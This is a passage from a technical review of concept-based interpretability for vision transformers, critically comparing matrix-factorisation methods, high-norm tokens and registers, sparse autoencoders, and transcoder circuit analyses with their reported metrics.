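The new target also improved insertion and deletion scores. For LIME on COCO in Llama, insertion rose from 0.397 to 0.438 and deletion fell from 0.007 to 0.005. But changing the target also changes what these scores measure, and part of the improvement may arise because an image's tokens naturally resemble an average of some of them.

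### The exception for sparse autoencoders

The tail mattered much less when the concept vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, which finds its directions without concept labels. Goldberg and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for a late layer of CLIP and chose the direction that best detected each concept. The highest token and the mean then had the same F1, 0.58 on COCO and 0.67 on Pascal. F1 also changed little with δ.

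The researchers suggest that the autoencoder's training removes weak responses and shrinks strong ones, so extreme scores stand out less from moderate ones. Removing weak responses would also help the mean by reducing the noise in it. Autoencoders for Gemma, a language model, gave a similar result on text, where the highest token was less than 0.01 ahead of the best alternative on all three datasets. For images, the researchers tested only one autoencoder at one layer, so the exception may not hold for other vision models. On COCO, the autoencoder's F1 was well below the 0.79 that classifier weights reached in CLIP, although the researchers could choose among layers for the classifier weights.

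### A detected concept may still go unused

These detection scores show that an outside detector can find "dog" in a few tokens. Because none of the scores involves a class logit, they don't show that a classifier built on those tokens would use them to identify a husky.

Detecting concepts from the highest-scoring token gave an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, while Llama's own answers reached only 0.69. Llama may fail to use information that its image tokens contain, although the odd category names could also explain some of the difference.

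*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the best detector does not always give the most useful concept vector. The study trained probes to recognise combinations of colour and shape in three vision-language models. Some probes averaged all the tokens, while others learned how much weight to give each token. The averaging probes were less accurate, but their concept vectors, when added to the activations, steered the models' answers better than those from the basic version of the weighted probes. Vectors obtained by other methods steered the answers better than either.

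A researcher could remove the concept direction from only the SuperActivator tokens, measure how far the class logit falls, and compare this with the effect of removing it from an equal number of other tokens inside the region. The result would probably depend on the layer, because Wang and Lu found that a cue's influence moves away from its original location about halfway through ViT-B/16. A SuperActivator in a late layer could therefore reliably indicate that the image contains a dog but have almost no effect on the classification.

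## Matrix factorisation applied to patch tokens

Goldberg and colleagues knew which concepts to look for because their datasets listed them. Without a list, an analyst can use an algorithm to find recurring directions in the activations and then name them. The best-known algorithms of this kind were built for convolutional networks. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (July 2026) reports that a new one works well on those networks but fails on ViT-B/16.

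### From clusters to sums of concepts

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations, 2019) cuts the images of one class into segments of similar colour and runs each segment through the network. It then clusters the activations, so that segments showing wheels, for example, ideally end up together. TCAV can score each cluster as a concept. The weakness is that ACE must assign each segment to a single cluster, even if the segment shows half a wheel and half a road.

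Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. The analyst puts the activations in a table A, with one row per image region and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller tables that minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the strengths of the concepts in one region. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Here is a tiny example with three regions, three channels and two concepts:

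| Region | Activation | Strength of concept 1 | Strength of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Road | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel on a road | (1, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The concept vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and the third activation is their sum.

ICE (Invertible Concept Explanations) treats each position in a feature map as a row. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) notes that n images with h × w feature maps give n × h × w rows. Reshaping one column of U to the original grid gives a concept map for each image. CRAFT instead uses random crops of the images as rows. For a new image, Fel and colleagues keep W fixed and find the non-negative concept strengths that best reconstruct its activation.

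A factorisation can reconstruct activations well and still change the model's prediction. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and passed CRAFT's reconstructions of their activations to the classification head. For the class "train", only 40% of the images kept the correct label. FACE therefore adds a penalty for any change in the predicted probabilities.

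They compared the methods with C-insertion and C-deletion, using accuracy instead of a class score. The deletion score is the average drop in accuracy, so higher is better here. On ten ImageNet classes, ACE scored 0.69 for insertion and 0.51 for deletion, CRAFT scored 0.93 and 0.75, and FACE scored 0.97 and 0.89.

### What changes when activations can be negative

NMF suits convolutional networks because many of them apply ReLU, which leaves no negative activations, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) points out. Requiring the factors to be non-negative also makes the result easier to interpret, because concepts can only add to each other and can't cancel each other out.

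Transformer activations can be negative. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, attribute this to GELU, which transformers typically use in place of ReLU. But replacing GELU with ReLU wouldn't remove the negative values, because each layer adds the output of a linear map to the residual stream, and that output can be negative.

Plain NMF can't reconstruct negative numbers, so the closest it can get to (−1, 2) is (0, 2). If a token's negative entries are as numerous and about as large as its positive ones, the reconstruction misses at least half of the token's squared length.

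The two standard fixes are semi-NMF and convex NMF. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the concept vectors but keeps the strengths non-negative, so (−1, 2) can be a concept vector with strength 1. Convex NMF, which Kowal and colleagues use, makes each concept vector a weighted average of real activations. Both lose part of the original advantage, since concepts can now cancel each other. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1), each with strength 1, add up to (0, 2), so the first channel is zero even though both concepts are present.

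### Fixing the names first

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverses the usual order. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. To locate each phrase, LAD draws a small red circle at one grid position after another and uses CLIP to measure how well each marked image matches the phrase. These similarities form a table S, which takes the place of U and stays fixed. LAD then learns only the concept vectors:

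minimise ½‖A − SWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in W

To explain a new image, LAD drops the CLIP scores and fits new strengths to the network's activations, as CRAFT does, so the maps come from the network under study. But LAD doesn't constrain the new strengths to match the phrase. The label "whiskers" is inherited from the earlier fitting step, and someone still has to check it.

The results on convolutional networks are strong. These are for a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, where accuracy is the share of images that keep their predicted class after the rebuild:

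| Score | ICE | CRAFT | FACE | LAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Insertion | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.973 |
| Deletion | 0.545 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.902 |

When the researchers let the algorithm learn the strengths instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions the classifier uses. They may be right, but the optimisation could also have contributed to the difference. For the class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues raised FACE's deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92 just by replacing a random starting point with a structured one.

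LAD did less well on photographs of skin lesions. Its insertion score was 0.980 but its deletion score was only 0.418, and the maps mostly highlighted the edge of the lesion and the skin around it. The classifier was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, so a gap between the two scores is not unique to transformers. But ConvNeXt, like transformers, uses GELU and has signed activations, which may have contributed to the gap.

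### How insertion can be 0.98 and deletion 0.02

For ViT-B/16, the researchers factorised the patch tokens just before the last transformer block. They replaced these tokens with their reconstructions, kept the original [CLS] vector, and ran the rest of the network. The accuracy and insertion scores were both 0.98, and the deletion score was 0.02.

These numbers look contradictory. Insertion suggests that the concepts are enough for the classification, while deletion suggests that removing them does almost nothing. The formulas that Bhusal and colleagues give for FACE explain how both can happen. (Bhusal also worked on LAD, which uses the same two scores.) With 25 concepts, they are

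insertion = (1/25) × area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 25 concepts

deletion = (1/26) × Σ (A₀ − Aₖ), for k = 1 to 25

where A₀ is the accuracy with all the concepts and Aₖ is the accuracy after removing the top k. Three imaginary networks give these scores:

| What the classification needs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The top concept | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Any one of the 25 concepts | 0.98 | 0.04 |
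| None of them (accuracy is always 0.98) | 0.98 | 0.00 |

In the first two networks, accuracy is 0 without concepts and 1 as soon as a sufficient concept is present. The insertion score is then 24.5/25, or 0.98, the highest possible when accuracy starts at 0. On a set of retinal photographs, LAD, FACE, CRAFT and ICE all scored 0.980. The insertion score therefore hardly distinguishes between methods, perhaps because each factorisation uses images of a single class and almost any of its directions contains evidence for that class.

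The transformer's scores are closest to the third row. A deletion score of 0.02 means the 25 drops in accuracy add up to about 0.52. Even if the whole loss came at the last step, the network would still classify 46% of the images correctly with every concept removed. If the loss were spread evenly, it would classify about 96% correctly.

The obvious reason is that the [CLS] vector is untouched, and the patch tokens have only one attention step left to change it. The paper gives this reason too, and says that the deletion score isn't comparable with those of convolutional networks.

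The same objection applies to the two high scores, which the researchers treat as evidence that LAD rebuilds the tokens well. If the network classifies nearly as well with empty patch tokens, it will also do so with badly rebuilt ones. LAD probably did rebuild them badly, because the researchers ran it "without modification", so its non-negative vectors and strengths could not produce any of the tokens' negative entries. Reporting the accuracy with no concepts present would have exposed the problem.

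### Why the maps spread over the image

The [CLS] vector isn't the cause of the poor maps. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile, although such a concept would be hard to locate in any network. Concepts defined by colour, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, had better maps.

One likely cause is that attention has mixed information between patches. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, measured how much a single output token reveals about the whole image. They trained linear classifiers to predict the ImageNet class from one token:

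| Token | DINOv2-S | DeiT3-M | OpenCLIP-B | DINOv2-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 74.8% | 81.1% | 75.8% | 81.6% |
| Random ordinary patch | 55.6% | 69.2% | 59.2% | 50.0% |
| Random high-norm patch | 57.0% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 68.3% |

A random patch often shows only grass or sky, so a classifier could hardly identify one of 1,000 classes from its token 69% of the time unless the token also carried information from elsewhere in the image. A concept vector that overlaps with this shared class information will respond all over the image.

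Training affects how much local information remains in patch tokens. From one ordinary token, a linear classifier identified the patch's exact position 45.5% of the time in DINOv2-G but only 7.5% of the time in DeiT3-M, even though DeiT3-M has far fewer positions. DINOv2's training includes predicting the content of hidden patches, which rewards local detail, while DeiT3 learns from class labels. A ViT-B/16 trained mainly on class labels may be more like DeiT3-M, which would make it a hard case for any method that draws maps from late patch tokens.

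### High-norm tokens and registers

Some patch tokens lose almost all their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found tokens with unusually large norms (lengths) in uninformative parts of the image, such as plain background. Classifiers predicted the image's class more accurately from these tokens than from ordinary patch tokens, but the tokens contained less information about their own patch. The paper hypothesises that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store global information. It proposes training the model with registers, extra tokens that can hold this information and are discarded at the end.

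Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed much of this but also found high-norm tokens in smaller models such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, though not in DINOv2-B. High-norm tokens also don't always hold more global information than ordinary ones. In PVT-b2, a transformer that shrinks its token grid from stage to stage, classification from high-norm tokens was less accurate than from ordinary tokens (63.5% against 69.3%). Registers removed the artefacts from DINOv2-G's attention maps and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 86.9% to 87.3%.

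*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes high-norm tokens without retraining the model, by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

In November 2026, *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* traced the problem to earlier layers. It examined background patches in DINOv2-L that received more attention from the [CLS] token in the last layer than any object patch did. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches were already taking in unusually large amounts of information from the [CLS] token. Their norms rose sharply only around layer 17, and the [CLS] token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

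To test whether the early step causes the later ones, the researchers blocked attention from patch tokens to the [CLS] token. The average norm of the selected tokens fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, while the average for ordinary background tokens fell only from 54 to 49. This is good evidence that information from the [CLS] token helps cause high norms. It can't be the only cause, because the selected tokens' average norm was still two and a half times that of the background tokens.

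Blocking the same path in OpenCLIP also improved localisation. When each patch was labelled by matching it to class names, the average overlap with the true regions on Pascal VOC rose from 33.4% to 40.5% without retraining, and fine-tuning raised it to 45.1%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Baxevanakis and colleagues, who found tokens in DINOv2-L that attracted a lot of attention without having high norms. The results may differ because the two studies measured norms at different layers. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured them after the last block, while the November study measured them one block earlier because norms drop sharply in DINOv2-L's last block.

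High-norm tokens can distort a factorisation as well as a map, because NMF minimises squared error. A token with a norm of 523 has about 95 times the squared norm of one with a norm of 54. If 2% of the tokens had norms that high, they would account for about two thirds of the total squared norm, and NMF would use many of its concept vectors to fit them. Scaling every token to the same norm first would prevent this.

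It is unclear whether high-norm tokens affected LAD's maps. The LAD paper doesn't report token norms for its ViT-B/16, and norms vary among other models of that size. A few extreme tokens would be more likely to produce isolated bright spots than the broad areas and outlines in the published maps, so general mixing seems the better explanation.

### Do other discovery methods work on both architectures?

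*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* presents its transformer result as a sign of a wider gap, stating that no existing post-hoc discovery method is designed for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. This is wrong as a general claim, but fair for ICE, CRAFT and FACE as published. Bhusal and colleagues say that FACE suits only convolutional networks.

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024), published two years earlier, is the clearest counterexample. It applied the same discovery method to three convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT-B and MViT. Like ACE, it clusters image segments, but it finds the segments in the network's activations. It then runs each segment through the network with the rest of the image set to zero, so attention can't bring in information from the surroundings.

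To test the concepts, they picked one at random from each of several layers and subtracted increasing amounts of it from the activations. In every network, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. This is much better than a deletion score of 0.02, although random directions are an easy comparison. Each concept is the average of a cluster of real activations, so subtracting it also removes whatever all activations have in common.

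Factorisation works on both architectures too. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses NMF for ResNets and Semi-NMF for vision transformers. It cuts each image into 16 pieces, enlarges them and factorises their [CLS] vectors. This avoids both of LAD's main problems, because the model computes its output directly from the [CLS] vector, and each vector can only contain information from its own piece. However, localisation is coarse, since each piece covers 64 by 64 pixels, the area of 16 patches. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) also applies Semi-NMF to models that process both images and text.

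The video study by Kowal, Dave and colleagues covers only transformers, but it shows that factorised concepts can have useful maps. They applied convex NMF to the keys inside individual attention heads, where the tokens' contents may be less mixed than in the residual stream. On a benchmark for following objects through videos, the best concepts overlapped with the true object by 43% to 46%. They chose these concepts using labelled masks, so the figures are best cases.

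They also found that masking a single concept had little effect on a transformer's output. To rank concepts, they instead masked large random sets of concepts across all layers thousands of times and averaged each concept's effect. Masking concepts in the resulting order lowered performance much faster than masking them in random order. A small effect from masking one concept can therefore mean that the network has the same information elsewhere.

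LAD's deletion score is thus near zero mainly because the researchers edited the patch tokens when the [CLS] vector no longer relied on them, and applied a non-negative factorisation to signed activations. The diffuse maps partly reflect a real difficulty with transformers, though its severity depends on the model's training and on the layer.

Testing a vision transformer that averages its patch tokens instead of using a [CLS] token would help separate these causes. With Semi-NMF at the last layer, removing every concept would leave the head with nothing to classify, as in a convolutional network. If the deletion score then rose while the maps stayed diffuse, the [CLS] token would explain the original score, and mixing would explain the maps. For ViT-B/16, the researchers could delete concepts in an earlier layer, before the [CLS] token has collected most of its information.

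## Sparse autoencoders trained on vision transformers

Matrix factorisation can handle a transformer's signed activations, but it loses much of their detail. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) described the tokens of DINOv2 with 2,000 concept vectors. Semi-NMF explained 67% of the variation in the activations and convex NMF 55%, while one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) explained almost 90%. Researchers can also train an SAE in small batches, like any other neural network, so it can learn tens of thousands of directions from millions of images.

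### A few active directions per token

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation a into a list of strengths z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

Here b and c are learned offsets. Each column of the matrix D is a concept vector, and together they form the dictionary. It usually has many more vectors than the activation has entries, for example 24,576 vectors for a token with 768 numbers. Rebuilding the token would be easy if the SAE could use all of them at once, so the training loss also penalises the strengths:

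loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers but the network has to store three concepts. Their vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder takes the dot product with each vector, and ReLU replaces the negative results with zero:

| Concepts present, each at strength 2 | Activation | Dot products | Strengths | Rebuilt activation |
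|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Second | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| First and second | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |

Two numbers can therefore represent three concepts, as long as only one is present at a time. Researchers call this superposition. A 768-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so several concepts can be present together without much interference.

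The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If λ is 0.1, the first activation has a loss of 0.2 at its true strength of 2, but a lower loss of 0.1975 at 1.95. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest strengths.

To fit a CAV, an analyst chooses a concept and collects perhaps fifty pictures of it. An SAE needs no labels, but someone has to name each direction afterwards, usually by looking at the images in which it is strongest. An SAE also produces two vectors per concept. The encoder's vector detects the concept, like a classifier's filter, while the decoder's vector represents what the concept adds to the activation, like a pattern. The decoder's vector is therefore the natural choice for measuring concept sensitivity.

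### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training the same SAE twice can give different concepts. To measure this, *Archetypal SAE* pairs each vector in one dictionary with a vector in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity. That average is the stability score. These are the results for DINOv2 over four runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Method | Variation explained | Stability |
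|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a penalty on strengths | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The researchers take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are new. It could also mean that every vector's closest match is about 57 degrees away. Either is a problem for an auditor. In one run, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another run.

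Their remedy, in the last row of the table, is to tie the dictionary to real activations:

D = WC + Λ

In this formula, the rows of D are the concept vectors. C contains 32,000 typical activations found by clustering. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of typical activations. Λ allows a small correction. Without Λ, the method is called an archetypal SAE.

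High stability alone doesn't show that the directions are right, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary vectors would be perfectly stable. Part of the gain may also come from how the concept vectors are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each run starts with cluster centres as its dictionary, so runs with the same centres would start with the same dictionary.

A test with known objects gives better evidence. The researchers made twelve sets of collages, each image combining four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and checked whether a single SAE direction could detect each object. On a ViT's activations, the relaxed archetypal SAE was 95.9% accurate and the TopK SAE 83.3%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the list, so the TopK SAE did only modestly better than this baseline.

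### Concepts that respond everywhere except on the object

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a stable SAE of this kind on DINOv2-B using 1.4 million ImageNet images. It has 32,000 concept vectors, about eight of which are active per token, and explained more than 88% of the variation.

They identified the concepts a task uses by multiplying each concept's average strength by the dot product of its vector with the weights of a linear classifier. Classification drew on a wider range of concepts than segmentation or depth estimation. It also relied on "Elsewhere" concepts, which respond all over the image except on the target object. They interpret these concepts as learned negations.

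Attention can carry information about a rabbit to the background tokens, so a direction may respond to the grass around the rabbit only when the rabbit is present. If it doesn't respond to the rabbit itself, its concept map looks like a map of grass, and an analyst can easily misname the concept. The analyst would have to show the model the same lawn without the rabbit to notice the mistake.

Fel, Wang and colleagues also question whether concepts are directions at all. The theory behind SAEs predicts that concept vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the vectors most important to a task overlapped more than random ones from the dictionary, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions. They suggest that a token is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place it near "rabbit" among animals, and another near "brown" among colours. A concept would then be a region around a landmark such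 as "rabbit", and a long enough step towards the landmark would overshoot the region. This would be a problem for any method that assumes that a longer step along a concept vector adds more of the concept.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the type of SAE may have contributed to it. *Archetypal SAE* compares SAEs on DINOv2 using coherence, the largest overlap between any two concept vectors, and reports 0.973 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.728 for the TopK SAE. The relaxed archetypal SAE keeps its concept vectors close to averages of real activations, which tend to resemble each other. Repeating the geometric analysis with a dictionary that lacks this constraint would help show whether the overlap comes from the SAE or from the model.

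### Can a name predict the response?

People can find a name for almost any set of a direction's top images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the name also predicts how the direction responds to other images. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model write a caption for every cell. A language model read the captions for five of a direction's top images, along with the direction's strength in each cell, and proposed a name. Using only the name and the captions, it then predicted the strengths in ten further images, five from the top ten and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

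They ran the test on 27 combinations of SAE, vision transformer and dataset. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the SAEs explained 89% to 99% of the variation. These are the results for a supervised ViT on 100 ImageNet classes:

| SAE | Directions active per token | Variation explained | Name score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 50% | 93% | 0.21 |
| TopK | 20% | 92% | 0.05 |
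| Matching pursuit (adds one direction at a time) | 0.8% | 89% | 0.42 |

The first two SAEs were hardly sparse. An SAE that uses half of its directions for every token can reconstruct activations well without separating the concepts, so its low score is weak evidence about SAEs that use eight directions out of 32,000. Density doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because the TopK SAE had fewer active directions than the first SAE but scored lower.

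A low score can also result from the captions, which describe large cells in general terms. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the problem comes from the SAE's concepts. The score is still informative, because shuffling the captions in one set-up reduced it from 0.35 to −0.01.

They also asked 16 people to do the same task for two directions, "branches" and "water". Most people found suitable names but had more trouble predicting the strengths. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, the model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This supports using a language model in place of people, but two directions are too few to be conclusive.

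The usual quality measures can't replace such a test. Reconstruction and the overlap between concept vectors were not strongly correlated with the name score, and neither was a published measure of whether a direction's top images resemble each other.

### Suppressing "blue feathers"

A correctly named direction may still have no effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about coherent top images, and cites an earlier study that tested directions by changing them. In that study, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, encode an activation, change one strength, decode the result and run the rest of the model. They also add back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so the edit simplifies to

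new activation = a + (new strength − old strength) × concept vector

The edit leaves the activation unchanged if a concept's strength stays the same. This avoids the problem of a reconstructed activation changing the predicted class before any concept is removed.

In one study, researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 directions on patch tokens from layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16. A separate linear classifier identified the 200 bird species in CUB with 79.9% accuracy. For a photograph of a blue jay, the researchers found a direction that seemed to represent blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the classifier's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" direction changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

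When a "sand" direction in DINOv2 was suppressed in every patch of a beach scene, a segmentation model labelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water" and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. Suppressing a "car" direction also removed a van, so "car" was too narrow a name for that direction.

These results are expected if the names were right. But they are selected examples, with no overall success rate and no comparison with edits of the same size in random directions. A blue jay already resembles a nutcracker, so other large edits might also have changed the prediction to a similar species.

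TCAV's concept sensitivity is the effect of a very small step along the concept activation vector (CAV), so Stevens and colleagues are too harsh when they argue that TCAV finds only correlations. Their method takes a large step and reruns the model, which is a better test, but an analyst could do the same with a CAV.

They also compared CLIP with DINOv2. CLIP's SAE had a direction that responded to the Brazilian flag, Rio de Janeiro and Copacabana's pavement pattern, while the closest one they found in DINOv2's SAE responded mostly to lamps. They conclude that learning from captions gives CLIP cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. That may be true, but if an SAE misses a concept in one training run, another run on the same model could still find it. Fitting a probe for "Brazil" to both models would test the conclusion more directly.

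### Removing directions across a whole dataset

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of SAE directions over all of ImageNet in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 directions and works on layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16. It includes the [CLS] token, so removing every direction leaves no untouched copy of the information. When researchers factorised only the patch tokens, the [CLS] token still held such a copy.

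CLIP classified 68.25% of the images correctly with its original activations and 64.82% with the rebuilt ones. Removing every direction reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Removing the directions most often active for a class also reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random directions had little effect.

This is stronger evidence of use than a few bird photographs, but random directions are an easy comparison because most are probably inactive in any given image. The opposite test keeps only a class's top directions, but the choice of directions appears to depend on the image's true class, so it may give the model information about the correct answer.

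Lim and colleagues then studied MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a new task by adding learned tokens without changing its weights. On a flower dataset, accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose from 56.3% to 88.1%, but the most active directions hardly changed. On average, 10.8 directions per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.02 entered or left that group. On satellite images, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 73.1%, while an average of 6.9 directions per class remained highly active and 4.1 became highly active. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to new classes.

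The SAE was trained on the original CLIP, so it might have no direction for a concept that adaptation created. Repeating the removal tests with different combinations of original and adapted models, including for training the SAE, showed that the SAE transferred well. This makes the conclusion more credible, although a small new concept could still be lost in the reconstruction error.

### Concept cones: discovered against supervised directions

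Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared SAE directions with directions learned from concept labels. The labelled directions came from a concept bottleneck model. SAE strengths can't be negative, so an SAE can only build vectors of the form

α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₘdₘ, with no negative α

The set of all such vectors is the SAE's concept cone. Rocchi and colleagues expect a good SAE's cone to contain each supervised direction, or a close approximation of it, built from only a few SAE vectors.

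An SAE with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can build the supervised direction (0.6, 0.8) exactly. The closest it can get to (0.6, −0.8) is (0.6, 0), which has 36% of the squared length. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. Here it is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, ignoring the penalty that keeps the combinations sparse.

They also measured how well a linear model could predict the supervised concept scores from the SAE's strengths (R²), whether the two methods agreed on the 20 most active concepts in an image (F1), and how closely individual concepts matched in direction and activity. As a check, they compared a trained TopK SAE with one that had random weights. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

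| Measure | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | CUB, trained | CUB, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.195 | 0.750 |
| R² | 0.763 | 0.204 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| F1 | 0.172 | 0.047 | 0.129 | 0.073 |
| Match between individual concepts | 0.343 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

The random SAE had by far the highest coverage, because random vectors point all over the space and combinations of them can approximate almost anything. Rocchi and colleagues therefore sensibly advise using the measures together, but a coverage of 1.3% still means that the trained SAE failed the containment test that motivated the paper. An SAE with a penalty on its strengths did better on CUB, at 0.58. The archetypal SAE reached only 0.27, so a more stable dictionary is not necessarily closer to human labels.

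Part of the gap may be because the supervised directions are filters, while the SAE's concept vectors are closer to patterns. Comparing the SAE with differences of averages for the same labels would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

The high R² suggests that the SAE keeps most of the information about the labelled concepts but spreads it over many directions. On CUB, even random weights kept most of this information, so R² alone is weak evidence that training found the right concepts. Goldberg and colleagues also found that classifier weights detected COCO concepts better than single SAE directions did. A probe is therefore the better choice for an analyst who already has labelled examples of a concept. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, such as the ski pants in the shovel example.

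### From colours to classes

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) traced which concepts appear at which layer in four twelve-layer vision transformers: a supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The study labelled individual neurons instead of SAE directions. Each layer has 768 output neurons. For each neuron, CLIP-Dissect found the images that activated it most among 113,305 photographs, then chose the best-matching word from a list of 20,000. The researchers kept only labels that matched better than the layer's average, which left an average of 309 to 331 neurons per layer, depending on the model.

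Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and in MAE they made up almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. The number of different labels roughly doubled, from fewer than 100 in the early layers. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons had the label "green".

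A ResNet-50 showed much the same order, even though a transformer, unlike a ResNet, can use the whole image from the first layer. The researchers suggest that complex concepts need several layers of processing even when the field of view is unlimited.

The trend appeared in all four transformers, but it describes only the neurons with clear labels. More than half of the neurons had no accepted label, and the labels would miss a concept spread over many neurons. Colour information may also remain in later layers that no longer have "green" neurons. In convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues could separate colours at every layer with a linear classifier. A late layer may therefore be suitable for testing a colour even if none of its neurons is labelled with that colour.

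The word list limits the results too. English has no common word for a slightly curved edge at 30 degrees, so the method would have to give a neuron that responds to one a poor label or none. SAEs trained at every layer could show whether the same order holds for directions that combine several neurons, though those directions would still need names.

### Reading circuits from weights

Knowing that "wheels" appears before "school bus" doesn't show that the model uses one to compute the other. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for such connections with a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of each MLP from sparse concepts at that layer and all earlier ones:

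predicted MLP output at layer l = D₁→ₗz₁ + D₂→ₗz₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗzₗ

Here zⱼ contains the concept strengths at layer j, and Dⱼ→ₗ describes what those concepts add at layer l. The transcoders use 6,144 concepts and a sparsity setting of 35, and were trained on ImageNet.

The connection from an early concept to a later one is the dot product of the vector the early concept adds at the layers in between and the vector the later concept detects. If "fur" adds (0.5, 1) and "dog" detects (1, 2), the connection is 2.5. Unrelated concepts can have large connections by accident, so Chen and colleagues multiply each connection by how often the two concepts are active together. If "fur" and "dog" are both active in 2% of cases, the final weight is 0.05. A connection of 3 between "fur" and "bus" would shrink to 0.003 if they were both active in only 0.1%.

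To test these weights, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the strengths of the ten most strongly connected concepts with their averages. The table shows the accuracy:

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by final weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
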